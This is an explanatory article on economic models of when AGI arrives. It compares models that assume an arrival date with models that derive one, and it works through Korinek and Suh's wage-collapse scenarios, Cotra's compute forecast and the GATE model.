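# Economic models that assume when AGI arrives and models that derive it

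## What it means to assume or derive the arrival of AGI

In most economic models that deal with it, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can perform every task human workers perform. Economists and AI forecasters have built models that relate AGI's arrival to output, wages, investment and computing power. Some models assume an arrival date and calculate the economic effects, such as what happens to wages if AGI arrives in 2031. Others derive the date from economic conditions, such as continued growth in investment. The two kinds share much of their structure, so it is easy to mistake an assumed date for a calculated one.

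Economists call a quantity exogenous if the modeller sets it, and endogenous if the model computes it from other quantities. In a model of a farm, rainfall is exogenous and the harvest is endogenous. A conditional scenario model takes the date of AGI, or the pace of automation leading to it, as an input. An endogenous-timing model computes the date from investment, computing power and research.

Conditional scenario models produce conditional forecasts, which describe what follows if the models' assumptions hold, without assigning those assumptions a probability. If such a model assumes that AGI arrives in 2031 and finds that wages then collapse, the result is not evidence that AGI will arrive in 2031. Some work of this kind doesn't specify a year. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) uses "post-AGI" as "a scenario class rather than a dated prediction".

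### Tasks, capital and bottlenecks

Both kinds of model usually rest on a task model, in which the economy makes its output from many tasks, and people do each task until machines can. The ancestor is a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate in a simple form:

$$Y = A\,X_1^{\alpha_1} X_2^{\alpha_2} \cdots X_n^{\alpha_n}$$

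Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the general level of technology, $X_i$ is the amount of task $i$, and the exponents, which add up to one, are the weights of the tasks. One unit of labour produces one unit of a task. Once the task is automated, one unit of capital (machines, buildings, computers) can produce that unit instead. If labour and capital go where they are most useful, the equation simplifies to $Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$, up to a constant, where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $\alpha$ is the combined weight of the automated tasks.

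Automation raises growth in this model because it replaces labour, which is in finite supply, with capital, which is not, according to BBVA OpenMind's account of Zeira. Capital accumulates when investment exceeds wear and tear. An economy that produces 100, invests 20 and loses 10 to wear and tear ends the year with 10 more units of capital; if it invests 30, it ends with 20 more. The extra machines produce extra output, part of which is invested in more machines. With a constant investment rate, output per worker grows in the long run at $g/(1-\alpha)$, where $g$ is the growth rate of technology and $\alpha$ is the weighted share of work that machines do. If technology improves by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5% a year when that share is one third and by 3% when it is two thirds.

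This is too strong. Automation has gone on for two centuries, so the model implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen, but they were roughly stable in the United States over most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues fix the model by changing how tasks combine. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose two equally weighted tasks, with one unit of each, produce an output of 1. If machines then increase the first task tenfold and the second doesn't change, output rises to about 4.3 with an elasticity of 2, about 3.2 with an elasticity of 1 (Zeira's case), and only about 1.8 with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can't exceed 2 however much the first task increases. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce task limits total output. Aghion and colleagues call this a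 "weak link" production function, and the weak links are the tasks that people still do.

In the model, machines then take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. At an illustrative rate of 2% a year, machines take over half the tasks in about 35 years and three quarters in about 70, but never all of them. Growth can stay steady, and in the paper's numerical example labour still earns around two thirds of income in the long run, even though it does a shrinking share of the work.

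Nothing in the economy determines that constant fraction. The three economists considered tying automation to research effort, as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had done before them. They decided against it because the result would depend on fine details of the research technology, and they wrote that "we do not have adequate knowledge on how to make these assumptions". This is a respectable reason for leaving a quantity exogenous, and anyone who derives a date has to answer it.

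### Effective compute and the threshold

To derive a date, a modeller needs a measure of AI progress that spending can increase. The usual choice is effective compute, which is the number of computing operations adjusted for better algorithms. If a data centre performs $10^{26}$ operations and a new training method gets the same result from a third as many, those operations now count as $3 \times 10^{26}$. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth from the research institute Epoch AI, cites studies in which better algorithms halve the raw compute needed for a given benchmark score every 9 to 16 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, bigger investment and better algorithms, and estimates that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year.

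The other ingredient is the full-automation threshold, the amount of effective compute at which a model assumes that AI can do all tasks. *GATE* uses a default of $10^{36.5}$ operations, taken from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), and puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at $5 \times 10^{25}$. The gap is a little under eleven powers of ten, so if effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would reach the threshold late in 2035. This calculation is much cruder than the model, where growth is not constant, but both get the date from the size of the gap and the rate of growth.

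### A test for telling the models apart

We can tell whether a model assumes or derives the date AGI arrives by changing the saving rate, or the amount of investment that goes into AI, while holding every other input fixed. If the date moves, the model derives it.

A reader can test whether a model derives AGI's arrival date by changing an economic choice in the model and seeing whether the date moves. This is more reliable than looking for sophisticated economics. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), a household chooses its saving optimally over an infinite future. If it saves more, the economy has more capital, and output and wages change, but the date of full automation doesn't. The paper has full automation arrive after 20 years in its baseline AGI scenario and after 5 in its aggressive one, taking both numbers from the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey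 Hinton gave in May 2023.

| Class | Model | What the modeller supplies | If saving rises | If AI investment rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date set directly | Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | Years to full automation: 20 or 5 | Date stays | Date stays |
| Pace of automation set | Aghion and colleagues | Fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Pace stays; full automation never comes | Pace stays; full automation never comes |
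| Spending path set and compared with a compute threshold | Cotra | AI spending, compute prices, algorithmic progress, threshold | Date stays | Date moves |
| Investment determined inside the model | *GATE* | Preferences, returns to research, threshold | Date moves | Date moves |

A model can belong to two classes. Korinek and Suh, for example, also run a "business-as-usual" scenario in which machines handle ever harder tasks at a set pace but some tasks always remain out of reach, so AGI has no arrival date. In the fourth class, AI investment is an output, so the modeller can raise it only by changing something that determines it, such as the patience of the social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who chooses all investment to maximise people's welfare over time. A more patient planner gives up more consumption now, so effective compute grows faster and reaches the threshold sooner.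 Tom Davidson's 2023 model and the AI Futures Model fall between the third and fourth classes, because automated research speeds up progress in them but a formula governs spending.

Some models fit the table awkwardly because they produce no date. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) is closest to the first class because it assumes the arrival of transformative AI as one scenario, alongside others in which AI remains a tool. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months and that half of it goes to capability research. On that path, AI takes 18 months to get from automating coding to surpassing human scientists in every field, but those 18 months could start in any year.

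### Cotra's report as a set spending path

The best-known model in the third class has been around long enough for people to check it. It comes from a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She tried to forecast transformative AI, which she defined on the podcast AXRP (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, a different threshold from performing every task.

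Epoch AI divides Cotra's method into two questions: how much compute would it take to train such a system, and when could somebody afford that much? For the first, she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered six hypotheses about how much computation had gone into "training" it. One counts the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about $10^{24}$ operations over thirty years. Another adds up the computation performed by the brains of all the animals in evolutionary history. She weighted the hypotheses and combined them into a probability distribution for the compute that training would take with 2020 algorithms.

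For the second question she projected three trends: algorithmic efficiency, the price of computation and willingness to spend. Spending on the largest training run starts at 1 billion dollars in 2025 and doubles about every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme serve as points of comparison for that ceiling. GDP grows at an ordinary rate of about 3% a year, so an AI system that earned a fortune in 2035 would not increase the AI budget for 2036. This is a strange omission from a forecast about technology that multiplies growth by ten. It also puts the report in the third class, because the date depends on an assumed spending path and the model has no saving rate.

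The median was around 2050, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander describes the last step as simple division, and redoing it with later data shows what went wrong. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, which is 13.5 powers of ten below $10^{36.5}$. The report's inputs imply that effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, which covers that distance in about 24 years, by 2044. (Its actual median is later, partly because spending flattens out at the ceiling.) At the 10.7-fold growth rate that Alexander reports from later data, it takes 13 years, until 2033.

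Most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from algorithms. She assumed they would improve by about 30% a year, but the later data put the rate at about 200%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, adjusted its estimate towards slower progress, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her forecasts of hardware prices and spending were close, even though she assumed the path of spending, the input economists would most want to make endogenous. This is only one case over a few years, and spending could still diverge from her forecast if AI revenue keeps funding investment, but it suggests that not every exogenous input is a flaw.

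*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps the compute requirement fixed but replaces Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency with those of participants in a forecasting tournament. This substantially changes the model's output.

The blogger Nostalgebraist makes a more basic objection, that the report is a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, continues indefinitely. If compute grows without limit, it will cross any threshold, even an absurd one. Alexander replies that all forecasts have background assumptions and that the report is still useful because it calculates when the crossing happens. That is a fair reply about timing, but the objection still applies to *whether* AGI arrives, because growth that continues until it reaches a finite threshold produces AGI in every run. *GATE*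 has the same feature. Its investors can doubt that full automation is possible, but in the model enough compute always does bring full automation.

### Why the classes form a scale

Each class in the table after the first calculates something the previous class assumes, and needs new assumptions to do so. Models that assume a pace of automation derive the date of AGI, if there is one, from that pace and the number of tasks. Models that assume a spending path derive the pace from spending, prices, algorithms and the threshold. The fourth class also derives spending, from people's preferences and the returns to research, but still takes the threshold as given, so the planner can't influence it.

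Although *GATE* has the most endogenous investment of any model in the table, it takes its threshold of $10^{36.5}$ from Cotra's model, which has none. The figure is Cotra's rough central estimate for AI that speeds up growth tenfold. *GATE* uses it for AI that performs all tasks, which may well need more compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI "assumed rather than demonstrated", and that judgement also applies to any model that borrows the figure.

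Uncertainty about the threshold affects the AGI date less when effective compute grows faster. *GATE* allows thresholds from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$. If effective compute grows tenfold a year from the model's 2025 training run, it reaches the low end in 2032 and the high end in 2040, a gap of about eight years. At the 2020 report's rate of 3.6-fold a year, it reaches them in 2038 and 2052, a gap of about fourteen years.

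Some evidence suggests that the threshold distorts the forecast less than its enormous range implies. According to Alexander, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the report's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The mistake about algorithms distorted the estimates far more. But researchers get new data on algorithms every year and can quickly spot a wrong growth rate, whereas nobody can observe how much compute full automation takes until some system achieves it.

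## Working through a model with an assumed date: Korinek and Suh

A modeller who assumes AGI's arrival date doesn't have to guess how much compute full automation takes. Korinek and Suh fix the date and study how far wages rise beforehand, when they fall, and how fast the economy grows once machines can do every task. Their baseline model is simple enough that a reader can reproduce its main result with a calculator.

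### Tasks in order of complexity

Korinek and Suh break human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which is roughly the amount of computation a task requires. The automation index, $I$, is the complexity of the hardest task that machines can do at a given time. The automated share, $\Phi(I)$, is the share of all tasks at or below that level, written $\Phi$ from here on. If $\Phi = 0.6$, machines can do 60% of tasks.

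Capital can replace labour one for one in any task below the index, while only people can do the tasks above it. Output needs all the tasks, which combine with an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, set at 0.5 in the simulations. Tasks that only people can do are therefore weak links, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues.

Every task enters output in the same way, so firms spread capital evenly over the tasks that machines do and labour evenly over the rest. With total capital $K$ and total labour $L$, each automated task gets $k = K/\Phi$ units of capital and each human task gets $\ell = L/(1-\Phi)$ units of labour. Output is

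$$Y = A\left(\Phi\,k^{r} + (1-\Phi)\,\ell^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

where $A$ is productivity and $r = 1 - 1/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $r$ is $-1$ and the formula shrinks to

$$Y = \frac{A}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2/L}$$

Workers earn what one more unit of labour adds to output. For $\sigma = 0.5$ that is

$$w = \frac{Y^2}{A}\left(\frac{1-\Phi}{L}\right)^2$$

### Scarce labour and interchangeable labour

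These formulas hold only while labour is scarce, meaning that each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. In the simulations, the economy starts with 4.6 units of capital, 1 unit of labour and 60.8% of tasks automated. Counting all tasks together as 1, that is about 7.6 units of capital per automated task and about 2.6 units of labour per human task. Labour limits output, so it earns more than capital.

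Automation closes this gap from both sides. When machines become able to do more tasks, firms spread the same capital over more of them, while workers crowd into the tasks that remain. The two amounts become equal when

$$\Phi = \frac{K/L}{1 + K/L}$$

If there is as much capital as labour, this happens once machines can do half of all tasks, and with ten times as much capital it happens at about 91%. Past this point there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people do tasks that machines can also do. An extra worker then adds as much output as an extra machine. Output becomes $Y = A(K + L)$, and both wages and the return on capital equal $A$.

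In this model, the switch depends only on how much capital and labour there is for each task. The elasticity of substitution therefore does not appear in the condition for the switch, even though it strongly affects output. It does affect how high wages climb before the switch, and so how far they fall afterwards.

Along the way, automation pushes wages in both directions. It raises them because plentiful capital takes over tasks that scarce labour was doing, so the economy produces more and the remaining human tasks become more valuable. But it also lowers them, because displaced workers compete for fewer tasks. For a given amount of capital, the first effect is larger when machines do few tasks and the second is larger when they do most, so wages rise and then fall. In one of the paper's illustrations, with ten units of capital per unit of labour and an elasticity of only 0.2, wages climb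 steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. From about 83%, they drop by some 85%.

Before the switch, wages are high only because machines can't yet do workers' jobs. One unit of output buys one unit of capital, a machine that can replace one worker in any automated task. In the simulations, a worker initially earns 1.40 units of output a year, so a firm would recover the price of a replacement machine within a year if the machine could do the job.

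### Where the date enters

The automation index grows at a constant rate $g$, which Korinek and Suh motivate by Moore's law:

$$I_t = I_0\,e^{gt}$$

This equation alone does not determine when AGI arrives. Machines steadily become able to do more complex tasks, and they will eventually be able to do all human work if there is a limit to how complex it can get. Otherwise, there will always be some tasks they can't yet do.

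For their AGI scenarios, Korinek and Suh assume a limit and place it at

$$I^{\max} = I_0\,e^{gT}$$

The date enters through the difficulty of the most complex human task, which is set to exactly what machines will be able to manage after $T$ years. The growth rate of the index, $g$, therefore has no effect on the date, although it looks like the natural driver. If $g$ doubled, the top of the scale would move up to match, and machines would still reach it in year $T$.

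The scenarios also spread tasks evenly over the logarithm of complexity. Together with the starting share of 0.608, this makes the automated share rise in a straight line:

$$\Phi_t = 0.608 + 0.392\,\frac{t}{T}$$

Machines take over about 2% of all tasks each year if $T$ is 20, and about 8% if $T$ is 5. The even spread of tasks is a separate assumption about timing. If more of the remaining tasks were near the easy end, machines would take over most of them early and wages would collapse sooner, even if AGI arrived in the same year.

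The upper limit on complexity plays the same role as the full-automation threshold in *GATE*, but Korinek and Suh use an assumed date to calculate how far away the limit must be, whereas *GATE* uses the threshold to calculate the date. If the index were effective compute and grew tenfold a year, a date 20 years away would put the limit 20 powers of ten above today's level, and a date 5 years away would put it only 5 above. The corresponding gap in *GATE* is a little under 11 powers of ten. Korinek and Suh don't have to defend any such number, because $T$ alone determines the limit in their model.

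### What Hinton predicted

The two values of $T$, 20 and 5 years, are the ends of Geoffrey Hinton's range. The Next Web's *When will AGI arrive?* (2023) quotes his prediction on Twitter: "I now predict five to 20 years but without much confidence". He added that he might be totally wrong about "digital intelligence overtaking us". His earlier estimate was 30 to 50 years. In the week he left Google, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

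Hinton's prediction is about intelligence, but the model has no separate category for physical work, so full automation after five years requires machines that can lay bricks and change dressings as well as reason. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that robots able to do any human task will probably take longer than five years. This makes $T = 5$ hard to justify from Hinton's prediction, although it still works as a stress test.

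Hinton also gave a range without saying which part of it was most likely, and the scenarios don't supply those probabilities. Korinek comes closest to giving odds in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He puts the chance of each of three scenarios (business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in 5) at more than 10%, which rules out very little. More recently, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three paths for AI up to 2030 and "attach no probabilities to them".

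The number $T$ counts years from the start of a simulation, which can be any date. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts the 20 years at the end of 2025, so it reaches full automation in 2045, two years after Hinton's range ends.

### The calibration

The remaining ingredient is saving. The household that chooses how much to save owns all the capital and supplies all the labour, and it knows what is coming, including the date. The simulations use these values:

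| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate, $\rho$ | 0.04 | How much less the household values consumption a year later |
| Risk aversion, $\eta$ | 2 | How strongly it prefers steady consumption to a path that rises or falls |
| Depreciation, $\delta$ | 0.1 | Share of capital that wears out each year |
| Elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ | 0.5 | How easily one task makes up for another |
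| Productivity, $A$ | 0.5 | Output per unit of capital or labour after the switch |
| Labour, $L$ | 1 | Fixed |
| Initial automated share, $\Phi_0$ | 0.608 | Chosen together with capital to give labour 66% of income |
| Initial capital, $K_0$ | 4.6 | See above |

The household lets its consumption grow whenever capital earns more than enough to cover impatience and wear. If $R$ is the return on capital, consumption grows at

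$$\frac{R - \rho - \delta}{\eta}$$

At the start, $R$ is about 0.16, a little above the 0.14 at which the household would stop adding capital. If automation stopped on the first day, capital would rise slowly from 4.6 to about 5.1 and stay there. Growth depends on continued automation because productivity $A$ is constant in the baseline model.

After AGI, the return on capital is $A = 0.5$, however much capital accumulates. Consumption then grows at $(0.5 - 0.04 - 0.1)/2 = 0.18$, the 18% a year that Korinek and Suh report. Output and capital eventually grow at that rate too.

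The 18% growth rate deserves some suspicion, because sustaining it requires the household to invest 56% of everything the economy produces. Each unit of capital yields 0.5 units of output a year. The household reinvests 0.28 units of that output, and 0.1 units of capital wear out, so capital grows by 18% a year. If the household invested half as much, growth would be 4%. Full automation removes the limit that scarce labour places on growth, but the speed of growth still depends on how much people are willing to save and how productive machines are.

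### The four scenarios

In the business-as-usual scenario, the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit. Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, so automation is never complete. Output grows at about 2% a year. Wages and capital income grow at roughly the same rate, though labour's share falls slightly. Human tasks limit output, and automation eases that limit by letting workers concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, each 1% fall in the human share of tasks eventually raises output by about 2%.

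In the baseline AGI scenario, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse some time before year 20. Afterwards, workers earn the same as machines and economic growth rises towards 18% a year. The aggressive scenario compresses this into five years, with wages collapsing after about three. Growth also takes off sooner, because labour stops being scarce sooner.

The fourth scenario, a "bout of automation", mixes the two kinds of task distribution. Rapid progress automates a large fraction of tasks within a few years, but some tasks stay with people indefinitely, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Korinek gives priests, judges and lawmakers as examples of jobs a society might choose to keep for people. Wages collapse early, much as in the aggressive scenario. But capital keeps accumulating, and around year 9 there is enough of it to make labour scarce again, so wages start to grow.

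Wages recover because labour becomes scarce again once there is enough capital per worker. The threshold is 9 units of capital per worker if 10% of tasks stay with people, and 19 if only 5% do. Even a small share of tasks kept by people can therefore restore wages, but the smaller the share, the later the recovery. The economy in this scenario never reaches AGI as Korinek and Suh define it, but for several years workers' pay looks the same as if it had.

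### Working out the collapse by hand

The paper shows the wage paths as simulated curves. The formulas above give a rough version of these paths if capital is held at its starting value of 4.6. The figures in this calculation come from putting Korinek and Suh's parameters into their equations and are not the paper's own results.

Output at the start is

$$Y = \frac{0.5}{0.608^2/4.6 + 0.392^2} = \frac{0.5}{0.0804 + 0.1537} \approx 2.14$$

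and the wage is

$$w = \frac{2.1365^2}{0.5} \times 0.392^2 \approx 1.40$$

Labour's share of income is 1.40/2.14, or about 66%, which matches the calibration target. The switch comes when the automated share of tasks reaches $4.6/5.6 \approx 0.82$. People start with 39.2% of all tasks, and machines have to take over 21.3% of all tasks before the switch. That takes 54% of $T$, the time to full automation, or about 2.7 years if $T$ is 5 and 10.9 years if $T$ is 20.

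| Automated share | Year if $T = 5$ | Year if $T = 20$ | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.608 | 0 | 0 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0.82 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the model, wages fall by 64%, and they finish falling while machines still can't do 18% of tasks. Wages and output don't change between then and full automation, because firms have no spare capital to put into newly automatable tasks. A forecaster who expects wages to fall when AGI arrives would be more than two years late in the aggressive scenario and about nine years late in the baseline.

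Output rises by only 31% in total because this calculation leaves out the capital that people accumulate once machines can use it everywhere. That capital accounts for almost all of the growth in the AGI scenarios.

If capital stayed fixed at its starting level, wages would fall from the first day, because at that level the wage peaks when machines can do about 58% of tasks, and the economy starts at 61%. The slight rise in wages early in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario must therefore come from saving, which adds capital.

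Only pay collapses in the model, since everyone keeps working. Pay falls equally for everyone because all workers are identical and can move to any task at once. In Korinek and colleagues' newer model, AI affects only cognitive occupations and moving between jobs takes time. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5% below where they would have been without AI, wages in other jobs end up 34% above, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That scenario stops well short of full automation, so it doesn't contradict the collapse, but it suggests that a model with a single wage is a poor guide to the years before the collapse.

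The model's household does not become poor when wages collapse, because it owns the machines and receives the capital income that replaces its wages. Real people own very unequal amounts of capital, and the baseline model does not cover how those with none would live.

### How much saving can delay it

Saving adds capital, which makes labour scarcer relative to it. Korinek and Suh describe the path of wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and derive the saving rate at which the two cancel out. With their starting values, wages hold steady if the household adds new capital worth about 4% of output a year when $T$ is 20, or about 16% when $T$ is 5. Replacing worn-out machines takes another 22% of output.

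The share of output that must go to net investment to hold wages steady rises as automation proceeds. When machines can do 80% of tasks and capital has grown to 10, that share is about 18% in the 20-year case and about 71% in the 5-year case. Eventually the household can't invest enough to keep wages from falling.

With $T = 5$, even an absurd amount of saving delays the collapse in wages only briefly. Suppose the household consumes nothing and invests all its output. If we step the equations forward, wages climb to about 2.1 in the third year, then fall, reaching 0.5 about four and a half years from the start. The collapse comes less than two years later than it would if the household added no capital. With $T = 20$, the household has much longer to build up capital, so the same policy postpones the collapse until the final year, but it can't keep wages high after year 20.

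Proposition 5 of the paper generalises the argument by bounding wages. The lower bound is the wage path with capital fixed, calculated in the table above. The upper bound is the path on which the household always has as much capital as it could want, so the return has fallen to 0.14 and there is no reason to save more. Any saving behaviour that follows from the household's optimisation produces wages between these bounds.

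Before full automation, the limits are far apart. When machines can do 80% of tasks, the calibration gives a lower limit of 0.62 and an upper limit of about 4.2. At 90%, the limits are 0.50 and 13.7. At 99%, the upper limit exceeds 1,100, although reaching it would take about 8,900 units of capital, nearly two thousand times what the economy starts with. In principle, the little work left to humans can be very highly paid when there are enough machines.

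At 100% both limits are 0.50, because output after the switch is $Y = A(K + L)$, so one more unit of labour adds $A$ however many machines there are. Before full automation, saving can affect wages because extra machines raise them while people are still needed for the tasks machines can't do. After full automation, extra machines still increase output but don't make workers more productive, so saving no longer affects wages.

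Saving can't change the date AGI arrives, because investment adds only to $K$, and the equation for the automation index doesn't include $K$. A household that invests half its output in data centres gets more machines, but they can't do harder tasks than before. Because the model leaves out any effect of investment on what machines can do, Korinek and Suh can prove results such as Proposition 5 for any growth rate of the index and any pattern of tasks.

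### When some work always remains

If task complexity has no upper limit, the wage collapse is no longer inevitable and saving can determine the outcome. Proposition 7 covers this case, assuming that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. That fraction is $g\lambda$, where $g$ is the growth rate of the automation index and $\lambda$ measures how quickly tasks thin out at higher complexity. To get clean results, the proposition also fixes the saving rate at its long-run value instead of letting the household adjust it.

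The result depends on how this rate of automation, $\lambda g$, compares with two limits. The upper limit is the rate at which capital can grow when labour doesn't constrain it, $(A - \rho - \delta)/\eta$, which is 18% a year with Korinek and Suh's parameters. The lower limit is that rate multiplied by $1 - \sigma$, or 9% a year.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth of wages |
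|---|---|
| 1% (business as usual) | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 12% | 12% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| Above 18% | None; wages fall to 0.5 and stay there |

Faster automation makes wages grow faster, as long as the rate of automation is no more than 9% a year. In this range, capital is abundant and growth is limited by the number of tasks machines can do. Wages grow at $\lambda g/(1-\sigma)$, twice the rate of automation. Labour keeps a share of income, but that share is smaller when automation is faster.

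Between 9% and 18%, capital becomes the limit. Wages still grow for ever, but faster automation now slows them down, because workers lose tasks more quickly than new capital can make up for. Their growth rate is $(0.18 - \lambda g)/\sigma$. Output grows at 18% throughout this range, so wages fall ever further behind it and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (The March 2024 text of the proposition has labour's share converging to one here. That must be a slip for capital's share, since it contradicts the growth rates in the same sentence.)

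Above 18%, automation outpaces any capital growth the economy can sustain. Labour stops being scarce at some finite date, and wages collapse permanently to 0.5, the same level as in the AGI scenarios, even though machines never become able to do everything. At 12% a year, the model can produce very fast growth without a wage collapse.

These rates are far above business as usual. If the human share of tasks falls by 1% a year, it halves in about 69 years. At 9% it halves in under 8 years, and at 18% in under 4. The limits also depend on an optimistic calibration. If people saved less than the model's household does, capital would grow more slowly and wages would collapse at a lower rate of automation.

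Two versions of the paper's abstract give different conditions under which there is always enough work. In one, this holds if the distribution of task complexity has a "sufficiently thick infinite tail". In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, Korinek and Suh write that it holds if "automation proceeds sufficiently slowly". The economics catalogue EconPapers dates both versions to March 2024 and lists no revision from 2025, so the difference doesn't reflect a later change of mind. A thick tail means a low $\lambda$, slow technical progress means a low $g$, and wages depend on the product of the two. To apply the proposition, a forecaster needs to know both how fast AI is improving and how much human work lies beyond each new level of ability, and Korinek and Suh assume both.

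## Checking which results survive other assumptions

The wage collapse and 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's baseline come from full automation combined with three other assumptions: people can build capital without limit, productivity never improves, and firms use machines as soon as they can. A forecaster can keep the date of AGI and change these assumptions one at a time. If a result changes, it depended at least partly on something other than AGI.

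### A resource that nobody can make more of

Korinek and Suh extend their own model by adding a fixed factor, such as land, minerals or sunlight. (Computer chips don't count, because factories can make more of them.) Output becomes

$$Y = A\,X^{\alpha} M^{1-\alpha}$$

where $X$ is the combined output of all tasks, $M$ is the amount of the fixed factor, and $1-\alpha$ is the share of income its owners receive. With a share of 10%, doubling $X$ raises output by only 87%. The return on capital therefore falls as capital accumulates, and at 0.14 the household stops adding more.

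This is bad for workers, because wages hold up only while capital keeps pace with automation. When capital stops growing but machines keep taking over tasks, labour eventually stops being scarce, even if people always keep some tasks. Workers then earn the same as machines, 0.14 in the long run, or about a tenth of the baseline's starting wage. Proposition 10 proves this for any pattern of tasks in which the automated share approaches 100%, so the result holds even without AGI.

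In the simulated example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the business-as-usual scenario. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour loses its scarcity after 25. Elsewhere, the paper sets the business-as-usual rate at 1% a year. At that rate, and with the baseline's starting capital of 4.6, labour would stay scarce for almost 80 years, and longer with further saving, so the simulation must use faster automation or much less capital. Proposition 10 holds either way, but 25 years is a poor estimate for an economy that automates at 1% a year.

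The damage to wages also comes long before growth ends. If $M$ is 1 and the other parameters keep their baseline values, capital stops growing at about 118,000 units, roughly 25,000 times the starting stock.

### Machines that do research

The baseline keeps productivity, $A$, constant. In another extension, research raises it, and machines can do research tasks as well as production tasks. Let $\Gamma$ be the automated share of research tasks and $\Phi$ the automated share of production tasks. The parameter $\theta$ measures how past discoveries affect new ones: it is positive if they help and negative if ideas get harder to find. Proposition 11 states that growth explodes, with output becoming infinite in finite time, once

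$$\frac{\Gamma}{(1-\Phi)(1-\theta)} > 1$$

More output buys more machines, the machines do more research, and the research makes everything more productive. If $\theta$ is zero and machines do 61% of production tasks, as at the start of the baseline, they need to do only 39% of research tasks to set off this feedback loop. If $\theta$ is −2, fully automating research sets it off only if machines also do at least two thirds of production tasks.

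Wages also rise with productivity again, even after a collapse, because a worker always adds at least $A$ to output. Labour's share of income still falls, because output grows faster than wages. The date of AGI doesn't change, since research here raises $A$ without affecting the automation index.

The proof generously assumes that tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1 in both production and research, so enough machine research can make up for any shortage of human researchers. In a simulation where Korinek and Suh no longer fix the elasticity in production at 1, output still explodes shortly after year 10. The newer model by Korinek and colleagues assumes instead that physical tasks hold research back. Automated research then raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues regard this estimate as a likely lower bound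 because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation and can't produce an explosion.

Fixed factors and automated research push wages in opposite directions. Korinek and Suh expect both to matter eventually, but they don't put them in one model, so a forecaster can't tell from the extensions which effect would be larger.

### Holding automation back

Suppose a government wants wages to grow as fast as possible and can stop firms from automating tasks that machines could do. Under the baseline parameters, it should let machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the 20-year AGI scenario, this limit starts to hold firms back only after about year 14, because until then machines can't do enough tasks for firms to exceed it.

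The policy limits adoption without changing the date the modeller assumed for full capability, so machines can still do every task in year 20. On the 9% path, people would still do about 6.5% of tasks in that year and about 1% in year 40, and wages would keep growing.

The economy eventually loses almost 100% of its potential output. The loss is small at first, but while labour is scarce, the return on capital stays below the 0.5 it earns after full automation. The economy therefore accumulates capital more slowly and falls further behind its potential every year.

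Fast wage growth doesn't secure labour's share of income either. Under the formula in Proposition 7, labour's long-run share is zero at a pace of exactly 9% a year. At 5%, wages would grow more slowly, but workers would keep about 29% of income. A government that cares about labour's share should therefore choose a slower pace than one that cares only about wage growth.

Such limits might also be hard to maintain. Korinek and Suh point out that if AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be difficult to defend reserving the job for humans.

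### When the machines aren't there yet

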